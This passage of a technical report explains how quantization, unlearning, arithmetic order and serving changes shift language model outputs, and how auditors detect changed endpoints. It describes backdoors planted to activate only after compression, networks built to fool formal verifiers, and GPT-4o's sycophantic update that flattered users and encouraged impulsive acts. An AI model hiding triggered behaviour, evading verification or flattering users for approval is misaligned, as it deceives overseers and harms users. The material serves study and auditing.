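| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

In the last row, a control, rounding did not raise the score of a model that had never seen the novels, so the text that returned in the unlearned models must have survived in their weights. The 8-bit copies, by contrast, stayed close to the full-precision results.

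The headline percentages somewhat exaggerate the rise. In the paper's main example, the first figure is relative to the full-precision original and the second to the original's 4-bit copy, which scores lower on memorization. With the full-precision original as the baseline for both, the average of the two memorization scores across both data sets rises from about 23% to about 62%. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a similar rise on the news data, from about 13% to 54%.

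Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the small weight changes that unlearning methods make to avoid damaging other abilities. Suppose unlearning lowers the weight in the earlier example from 0.33 to 0.31. At four bits, both values round to 0.3, so the edit disappears. At eight bits, they round to 0.33125 and 0.3125, so most of the edit survives. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation.

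Vanishing edits are probably only part of the explanation. If unlearning lowers another weight from 0.36 to 0.34, the 4-bit value drops from 0.4 to 0.3, which is five times the original change. When weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, these larger changes compensate on average for the edits that vanish. The total edit then survives, but in fewer weights and mixed with much larger rounding errors. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning* adds an explanation based on curvature. Unlearning often finds only a narrow region of weights in which the model withholds the material, and even a small change to the weights can move the model out of it.

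Larger edits survive compression better but can damage the model. Zhang and colleagues used bigger training steps on the parts of the model most relevant to the novels. For negative preference optimization with a KL penalty, the matching score was then 17.6 at full precision and 16.1 at four bits. With another method, the model's score on factual questions fell from 6.7 to 0. The researchers say that the results depend heavily on the settings. Gradient ascent without any protection also stopped the model from reproducing the novels at four bits, but only because it had made the model useless.

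### Confidence, refusals and rarer languages

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion weights whose average confidence was 68% and accuracy 49%. Rounding the weights to six bits did not widen this gap. Rounding them to four bits lowered accuracy to 35% but left average confidence at 68%, so the loss of accuracy could not be detected from average confidence.

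An accuracy test would have detected that change, but calibration can worsen while decisions stay the same. When Khan and Tiwari deleted the top six layers of their decision model, only 0.9% of decisions changed on questions similar to its training data, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Dividing the logits by a single fitted number, known as a temperature, reduced the gap to 3.6%. One number could not have corrected random errors in thousands of answers, so most of the change must have been systematic. Dividing by a temperature does not change which option ranks highest, so it could not restore the 9.1% of decisions that had changed on questions from public benchmarks.

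Other studies found little effect on confidence. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence usually changed little, although it fell by 13% for a 4-bit Llama 2 model on one data set. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a system that declines to answer when it is unsure, with a limit of 10% on the risk of error. All three models stayed within the limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The system adapted its threshold to each compressed copy's scores, and compression affected the share of questions it answered more than the risk of error.

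The evidence on refusals of harmful requests is mixed. *SafeStart* (2026) cites a finding that quantizing the weights is close to neutral for most models, while *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites an earlier study that found compression could weaken or strengthen refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how refusals could fail suddenly when an operator rounds the stored results for earlier tokens in a conversation, which can be done without changing the weight file. If many harmful prompts have about the same margin in favour of refusal, they will tend to fail at the same level of rounding noise. If every margin were 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would reverse 2.3% of refusals, and doubling the noise would reverse 16%. A compression setting that seemed safe could therefore be close to an unsafe one.

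An average can hide losses in a rare language. If 5% of a benchmark is in Swahili, a 20-point fall in Swahili accuracy lowers overall accuracy by one point. Compression methods can also rank differently on accuracy than on other measures. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that three 4-bit methods lowered one reasoning model's accuracy by between 0.80 and 3.39 points. The two methods with the larger losses more often preserved or improved how consistently the model reasoned in the expected language. Khan and Tiwari cite work by Hooker and colleagues, who found that compressed networks with matching accuracy differed from the originals on a narrow subset of examples. These differences are harder to dismiss as noise if they affect the same kinds of input, or the same people, each time.

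### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Compression can accidentally produce behaviour that is absent at full precision, as when unlearned text returns. People can also deliberately hide behaviour in a model so that it appears only after compression. Researchers demonstrated this for pruning and quantization in 2021, and Evans and Tanner demonstrated it for low-rank compression. Their models kept their accuracy at full precision, and compression reliably activated the hidden behaviour.

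Rounding enlarges some differences between weights and erases others. For example, rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns weights of 0.049 and 0.051 into 0 and 0.1, which increases the difference between them fifty-fold, from 0.002 to 0.1. Two models that are almost identical at full precision can therefore behave differently once compressed, and tests of the full-precision versions may not reveal this.

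Evans and Tanner's margin bound can rule out such a change only for an answer whose margin is known. It therefore does not cover unchecked inputs, including any that an adversary chose to trigger a hidden behaviour.

A tester therefore needs to examine the compressed copy itself, using the same format and software as its users. Khan and Tiwari found that a standard 8-bit option in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, changed 30% of their model's decisions. Keeping one type of layer at full precision reduced this to 2.9%. The result also depends on the test questions. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of decisions on data like the model's training data and 21.4% on public benchmarks. Testers also can't assume that a result at one precision holds at another, since Zhang and colleagues' unlearned models would have passed a test for the novels at 8 bits and failed it at 4.

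## Experiments that change program code and arithmetic

Besides the weights, the code that runs or trains a model can change. Software engineers studied small edits to programs long before language models existed. Schulte and colleagues made random edits to 22 programs, 14 of them off-the-shelf software such as the search tool grep, and measured how often the edited programs still passed all their tests. Each edit deleted a piece of code, copied it to another place or swapped two pieces. The researchers edited both the source code and the assembly instructions compiled from it. To avoid inflating the results, they edited only code that at least one test ran, and counted variants that compiled to the same program only once. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs passed all their tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

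Weak tests probably explain part of this, but the share of neutral edits was never close to zero, even with thorough tests. It averaged 26.7% for four sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction, and 43.7% for the off-the-shelf programs, whose tests ran about 38% of their statements. The researchers conclude that robustness depends little on the quality of the tests, but for the audio encoder oggenc, 22.1% of the assembly edits were neutral with one set of tests and 72.3% with another. A different set of tests also runs different code, which changes where the edits fall.

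### Why errors fade inside a program

To find out why so many edits do no harm, Schulte and colleagues examined by hand 35 neutral variants of a sorting program, all of which still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the blank space they printed, ten changed internal values that did not affect the output, and six did unnecessary work.

Many steps in a program discard information, so an error may not affect what comes after them. If a program only checks whether a total is above 1,000, an edit that changes the total from 1,999 to 2,001 does not change the result. A language model that always picks the token with the highest logit also discards information, so small shifts in the logits often leave its text unchanged.

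Calculations that repeatedly improve a guess can also recover from errors. One method for finding the square root of 2 replaces a guess g with the average of g and 2/g. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. If an edit changes the 1.5 to 3, the program still reaches 1.4142, but two steps later.

Neutral edits can also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues built chains of up to 250 neutral edits to a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines. As the chains grew, the variants became more tolerant of the next edit, even when the researchers did not let them grow longer than the original. By contrast, the neutral path from weights 2 and 3 to weights 20 and 0.3 made the network less tolerant. Selection probably explains the difference, because variants that tolerate edits leave more working descendants at each step, whereas nothing on the path through the weights favoured tolerance.

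### Alike on visible tests, different on hidden ones

In a second experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and wrote a test for each bug. They withheld these tests while generating 5,000 neutral variants of each program. The variants were identical on the visible tests, but in eight of the programs at least one variant passed a withheld test that the original failed. Of the 55,000 variants, 207 repaired a bug, and together they repaired 12 of the 55 bugs.

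The original program failed every withheld test, so the experiment could detect only improvements. It does not show how many of the 55,000 variants lost some untested ability. Reading the edited lines would not always have helped, since 88% of the repairs changed code more than five lines away from the bug.

Software engineers usually interpret a surviving edit less favourably. In *mutation testing*, each edit, or mutant, represents a possible programming mistake that good tests should detect, so a mutant that passes is evidence of a gap in the tests.

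Some mutants pass because no test could detect them. Suppose a program returns a if a > b and otherwise returns b, and an edit changes the condition to a ≥ b. The two versions return different variables only when a and b are equal, so the result is always the same. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, so people often have to examine the survivors by hand. In four earlier studies, Schulte and colleagues found that between 6.17% and 9.92% of mutants were equivalent to the original. Those studies used different kinds of edit, so their figures only roughly indicate how many of the 36.8% were equivalent. At most six of the 35 sorting variants in the sample could have been equivalent to the original.

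Schulte and colleagues object that tests strict enough to catch all other mutants would reject correct programs. In their example, two programs must return the smallest of three numbers. One compares the numbers, and the other sorts the list and returns the first item. Both are correct, but they can give different answers for a list of four numbers, which the specification doesn't cover. Whether a hidden difference matters therefore depends on the specification, and a language model rarely has one precise enough to settle this.

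### Edits to code that trains networks

Mutation testing is harder to apply to a program that trains a neural network, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs of the unedited program can produce networks with different accuracy. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and an edit lowers the average by the same amount. If a tester trains one network with each version of the program, the network from the edited version will score higher about 24% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need to train about 16 networks with each version. A mutant that survives a smaller experiment may be neutral, or the experiment may have missed its effect.

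### Why the same program adds in a different order

An inference engine can also give different results without any change to its code, because it may add the same numbers in a different order. The order can matter even in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart. For example, (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2, but (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 gives 2⁵³ because each 1 is lost in rounding. Longer sums have more possible results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 102 different totals from 10,000 shuffles of eight numbers whose true sum is zero.

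In language models, the order in which numbers are added changes with the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. A common alternative explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the cause in language models, because the models' standard routines do not let finishing order affect the result. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same answer every time.

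*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a routine that uses two processors to add up rows of four numbers. Given one row, the routine splits it between the processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). Given four rows, each processor adds whole rows from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. For the row 2⁵³, 0, 1, 1, the first method gives 2⁵³ + 2 and the second gives 2⁵³. The row's total therefore depends on how many other rows the routine receives.

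Changing the GPU can also change the arithmetic. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that software libraries choose different routines for different GPUs, and that the GPUs' specialized matrix units round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Some programs try several versions of a routine and keep the fastest. When the researchers ran such a search on three types of GPU, it chose the same version on all three for only 3 of 9 sizes of calculation. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one of the nine sizes.

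### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely token. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

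The wording of a model's answers can change without affecting its accuracy, but sometimes accuracy changes too. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek in 12 settings that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings. The paper's abstract reports this as a variation of up to 9%, which understates the spread, because a standard deviation that large means the best and worst settings must have differed by at least 17 points, or more than five problems. On a set of 500 problems, the text of over 90% of the answers differed between settings, but accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points.

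Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks, using three types of GPU. In 16-bit arithmetic, between 31% and 100% of problems got different text on at least two of the GPUs. Outputs also differed between some runs on the same GPU with different random seeds, although the seed should have no effect when a model always picks the top token. These differences appeared in between 6% and 25% of comparisons for ten of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and in none for the other two. The researchers attribute them to how the server had grouped the requests.

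The researchers also found an apparent hardware effect that came from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave it different inputs. Before the researchers held the date constant, this alone caused apparent differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems.

Felicio's formula for compressed models applies here too. It puts the chance that a token changes at about ½ρs, where s is the average shift in the margin and ρ is the density of margins near zero. Cooper and colleagues measured a ρ of between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the model. The chance that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is then

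1 − (1 − ½ρs)ᴸ

With 16-bit arithmetic, switching between GPUs typically moved the margin by about 0.06. If ρ is 0.1, this would change about 0.3% of tokens, enough to alter 59% of 300-token answers and nearly all 2,000-token answers. This explains why reasoning models, which write long answers, rarely give exactly the same answer twice. With 32-bit arithmetic, the shift was closer to 0.00002, which would alter about 0.2% of the longer answers. The rates predicted by the researchers' full version of this calculation were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates.

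Increasing precision enough to make the shifts ten times smaller makes changed tokens ten times rarer, but they disappear completely only if the program adds numbers in the same order every time.

### Making the output repeatable

Engineers have tried both approaches. The table lists the main methods and their reported costs.

| Method | What it does | What it keeps the same | Reported speed or memory |
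|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | makes rounding errors smaller | nearly all text, across GPUs and batch sizes | about twice the time and memory of 16-bit |
| LayerCast | stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32 | nearly all text, across GPUs and batch sizes | 34% less memory than full 32-bit |
| Batch-invariant routines | add in the same order for every batch size | all text in the test, on one system | 42 seconds for a job that took 26 |
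| CoRun | keeps the shape of each batch fixed | all text in the tests, on one system | 32.6 milliseconds per step, compared with 19.4 normally |
| ReproFuse | fixes the order inside matrix multiplications | nearly all text, across three types of GPU | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab released its batch-invariant routines the same year, and with them all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS built on this work to add repeatable output to SGLang, an inference engine. The loss of throughput depends heavily on the model and workload. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with an 8-billion-weight model, the routines reduced throughput by 38%, though the lab had not put much effort into optimizing them. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models.

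Two systems from 2026 avoid rewriting most of the routines. *LLM-42* describes a system that generates text at full speed, then checks it with a repeatable calculation and goes back if the two disagree. It does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable output. CoRun uses the fact that most standard routines treat every position in a batch alike, so a request's result changes only if the shape of the batch changes. It processes each prompt on its own, then generates text in batches of one fixed size, filling any empty places with dummy entries. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant routines in the same time. It does not guarantee the same output on different hardware or with new versions of the routines.

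Cooper and colleagues developed ReproFuse to give the same results on different hardware. Its matrix multiplications gave exactly the same results on all three types of GPU in every case they checked. With LayerCast, up to 0.51% of problems still produced different text on different GPUs. ReproFuse reduced this to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations and to a single problem in the twelfth, where two tokens had exactly equal scores on one GPU but not on the others. The researchers traced the difference to the attention routine, whose order of addition ReproFuse does not control.

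If the unedited model always gives the same text, any difference after an edit must come from the edit. Repeatable output isn't more correct, though, because near-ties are still resolved by rounding, even if consistently.

Small arithmetic differences can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another calculates how to update the weights, and the two may compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly with a standard correction, and also without one when both programs computed identical probabilities. The lab reports only one run of each kind, which is weak evidence of how often such collapses happen.

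### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Rounding also matters for formal verifiers, such as the software that Goldberger and colleagues used to find minimal repairs. A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can also prove every true statement of the kind it handles. These guarantees usually concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the network in use rounds its results.

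Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that rounding inside a verifier can produce false proofs. They designed small networks that gave different labels to different inputs, and tested them with MIPVerify, which its designers describe as complete. MIPVerify wrongly reported that the label never changed for all 8,500 versions of the simplest design, with each of three underlying solvers. The researchers also added a backdoor to a classifier of handwritten digits, and MIPVerify failed to detect it. They propose making a very small change to a network's weights before using it, which disables this backdoor and which ordinary networks usually tolerate. They conjecture that other attacks of this kind are possible.

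More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the whole problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which covers every output the deployed program could give. Many verifiers track a range of possible values through the network and round its ends outwards at every step, so that the range always contains the exact value. The example below, from Szász's presentation *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), shows how the range can still miss the program's actual output.

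| Order of addition | Exact sum | Result in 64-bit arithmetic | Verifier's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 only |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |

If the verifier uses the first order and the deployed program uses the second, the program's result lies outside the verifier's range, even though the verifier is right about the exact sum. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the program might add in any order. Simple rules, such as always adding the largest numbers first, do not guarantee a safe range. The researchers suspect that no efficient method can find the order with the lowest or highest result in general.

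One experiment used five altered versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Each was designed to behave normally under some arithmetic conditions and give wrong labels under others. One version's accuracy depended on the batch size. On a GPU with PyTorch, it classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. The accuracy of two other versions depended on whether the program used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

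The researchers then ran eight published verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations detected the planted behaviour in the easiest of the three versions that depended on the order of addition, and four detected it in the second. None detected it in the third, or in the version that misbehaved at a different precision from the verifier's own.

The failure on precision is more serious, because those networks gave wrong labels when the precision changed. The third order-dependent version never misbehaved in the eight environments tested, so the missed detection involves an order of addition that is possible but was not observed. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, because it is hard to list every order a complex system might use. All five networks were built to deceive, so the results do not show how often a proof about an ordinary network fails in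 use.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, but a standard result in numerical analysis suggests one approach. When a program adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|

where u is the largest relative error from one rounding, 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. For 1, 1 and 2⁵³, the limit is about 2, which gives a range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 and covers both results in the table. A verifier could widen its ranges by this amount at every sum. The wider ranges would make some true statements impossible to prove, and the formula assumes that the hardware rounds every addition correctly, which the specialized matrix units in GPUs do not guarantee.

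Szász and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be fixing the order, precision and rounding of the deployed program's arithmetic and having the verifier use the same ones. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of decimal or binary places and has a known limit on rounding error. A proof that follows one fixed order applies only to a program that uses that order, so an operator who later changes the GPU, the library or the batch size may need a new proof even though the weight file is the same.

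## Observations of deployed models that changed

Most people who use a language model never see its weight file, or the GPU, library and batch size used to produce an answer. They send text to an *endpoint*, an address where a company serves a named model, and get text back. The company can change anything behind the endpoint without changing the model's name. Researchers have developed tests that outsiders can use to detect such changes, and a few companies have published accounts of changes that went wrong.

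### Comparing samples of text

Auditors can rerun a benchmark to check whether a deployed model has changed, but a small drop in the score is hard to interpret. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), auditors usually can't afford to repeat a benchmark often enough to recognize a quantized copy. A higher temperature could also explain a lower score if the provider does not disclose the temperature.

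Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as an endpoint and a trusted copy of the weights, or the same endpoint in March and in June. For any two answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. The distance between the two sources is then

(average matches within the first sample) + (average matches within the second) − 2 × (average matches between them)

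Suppose each version of a model answers only "yes" or "no". The first version outputs "yes" 50% of the time, and the second outputs it 70% of the time. Two answers from the first version match with probability 0.50, two from the second with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.50. The distance between the versions is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. The tester can check whether chance could produce a distance that large by pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two groups many times, and recomputing the distance for each split.

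Counting matches position by position can miss a complete change. If one version answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and the other answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, the two never give the same answer, but the distance based on these counts is zero.

This weakness mattered little for the changes that Gao and colleagues tried. They sampled ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. The median chance of detecting a copy that had been quantized or watermarked (made to choose words that carry a hidden statistical mark) was 77.4%. The test was much weaker when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

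"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each. Eleven produced a different distribution of text from the weights Meta released. The test had a 5% false-alarm rate, so only one or two of the 31 would be expected to fail by chance if all were serving Meta's weights unchanged. The output of some of the 11 differed more from that of Meta's weights than a different language model's output would have.

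### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some endpoints also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain more information than the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Identical requests return slightly different log-probabilities, which could cause false alarms, so the method averages each token's log-probability over several requests and computes

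S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens. As with samples of text, shuffling the requests between the two groups shows how large S can become by chance.

To measure how small a change such methods can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it on between 1 and 512 examples, removing some of its weights, or adding noise to the weights. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, producing 290 copies. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher reading for an altered copy than for the original. Guessing would score 0.5. Logprob tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and model equality testing scored 0.670. The 95% intervals for the first two overlap widely, so it is uncertain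 whether logprob tracking is better overall.

Its advantage is clearer for the smallest changes. It could detect a single step of full fine-tuning on one example. It also reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas model equality testing did as well only when about half the weights were removed. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect, probably because it moved the weights much less. In the smallest model, one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and about as far as 256 LoRA steps.

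The main drawback is access. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities.

### Using near-ties as detectors

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes using only the first token of each answer. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely.

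At temperature T, with two candidate tokens and a margin m between them, the leading token has probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

Suppose an edit breaks an exact tie between two tokens by moving their logit margin from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If the margin were already 1, the top token would appear every time at this lower temperature, both before and after the edit. Low temperatures therefore make small edits much easier to detect on prompts with near-ties, but make other prompts almost useless for detecting them.

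The tester finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that give more than one answer. Rounding makes exact ties between the most likely tokens fairly common, though they would otherwise almost never occur, and small differences in the server's arithmetic can break these ties differently from one request to the next. B3IT therefore depends on the same randomness that causes false alarms in other tests. The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints.

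The simplest rule is to report a change whenever a token appears in one period but not in the other. If two tokens are equally likely, three new requests all return the same one 25% of the time even if nothing has changed. With five such prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%. Ten new requests per prompt would reduce that chance to about 1%. The researchers instead average the total variation distance over five prompts, with three new requests for each, and report a change if the average is high enough. On copies fine-tuned for a single step, this method scored 0.87 on the same scale as the TinyChange results.

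| Method | Access needed | Smallest fine-tuning change detected | False alarms | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | full text of answers | 42 steps, more than half the time | 5% per test in the experiments | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | log-probabilities of the first token | 1 step | tester sets the rate per test | $0.14 |
| B3IT | first token only | 1 step, with a score of 0.87 | depends on the threshold | $2.20 |

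The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices, but they don't all cover the same amount of testing. The $0.14 a year covers one request an hour, so a tester who compares groups of ten gets a new group only every ten hours. Ten requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is closer to the $2.20 for B3IT's 15 requests an hour.

Light quantization remains hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three methods, and none reliably recognized 8-bit copies of a Gemma model and a Mistral model. Detecting 4-bit copies can depend on the prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a prompt with many plausible answers exposed a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model on 42% of requests, while a prompt with fewer plausible answers exposed it on 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%. If a gateway sends only one request in ten to the copy,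 the first prompt exposes it on 4.2% of requests, so a tester needs about 72 requests for a 95% chance of catching it.

### What long-term monitoring found

Testing an unchanged endpoint every hour at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with e-values, which accumulate evidence over repeated tests. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the chance that the accumulated evidence ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues.

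Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They sent requests hourly and compared each group of 24 with the next. Their threshold was very cautious: they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. A single step of fine-tuning would probably cause a much smaller change, so the monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory tests.

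Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, about four times the rate. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, the number of false alarms among the 37 detected changes is unknown. Two of the 37 are probably duplicates, because they also appeared on the paid versions of the same endpoints.

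The 2026 study monitored 53 endpoints with B3IT for 23 days and found eight changes in behaviour that lasted at least four days. In one of them, which Together AI's public changelog confirmed, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. The changelog also mentions a replacement for a DeepSeek model, which may explain two changes that Chauvin and colleagues saw in that model at other providers.

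### What a detected change leaves unknown

Neither logprob tracking nor B3IT identifies what changed. New weights, coarser rounding, a different system prompt and a different type of GPU can all shift the probability of the first token. A tester with a trusted copy of the weights could apply each suspected change to it and see which one reproduces the shift, but nobody outside the company can do this for a closed model.

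The size of a shift is also a poor guide to whether users should care. On one endpoint in the 2025 study, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The researchers think the provider had made a superficial change to how it converts text to tokens. A harmful change could leave the reply to "x" the same, for example if it only made long answers worse or only took effect after a secret trigger. Changes that affect few requests are also easy to miss. If a server fault affects 0.8% of requests, a monitor that sends 24 requests a day has about an 18% chance of encountering it on a given day.

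Providers can also obstruct these tests, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there. A provider could also recognize the test prompt and send the old reply.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

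The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results.

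The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also become a training reward. If training teaches a model to earn approval by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in those ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that the trial lacked the right signals, but doesn't explicitly make this connection.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had become convinced from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a temporary fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

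### Faults in serving Claude

OpenAI had deliberately changed its model, but the problems Anthropic described in September 2025 came from the software and servers that ran Claude. One was the compiler bug exposed by the rewrite of the code that picks each token. Another error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A third occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word.

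The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it worse on 29 August, and it peaked two days later at 16% of requests. Because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and manual spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. An average score would have been poor at detecting the routing fault in its early weeks, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If the fault lowered accuracy on those requests by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. A tester comparing two separate samples with accuracy near 90% would need about 550,000 questions in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

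User complaints eventually revealed the faults. The first reports, in early August, looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not begin investigating until late August. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

### A product that changed around the same model

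For about six weeks in spring 2026, Claude Code users complained of declining quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that neither the model's weights nor the API, the interface that other companies' programs use, had changed. An outsider monitoring the API would therefore have found no change.

Two of the three causes were the bug that kept clearing Claude's earlier reasoning and the instruction to give shorter answers. The bug took more than a week to find, partly because two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its newest model, Opus 4.7, for review, it found the bug, but the previous model did not.

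The remaining cause was Anthropic's decision to make Claude Code spend less effort on reasoning by default. Internal tests had detected slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company judged this a good trade. It reversed the decision after users disagreed, having misjudged how much the worse results mattered to them.

| Change | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
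| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
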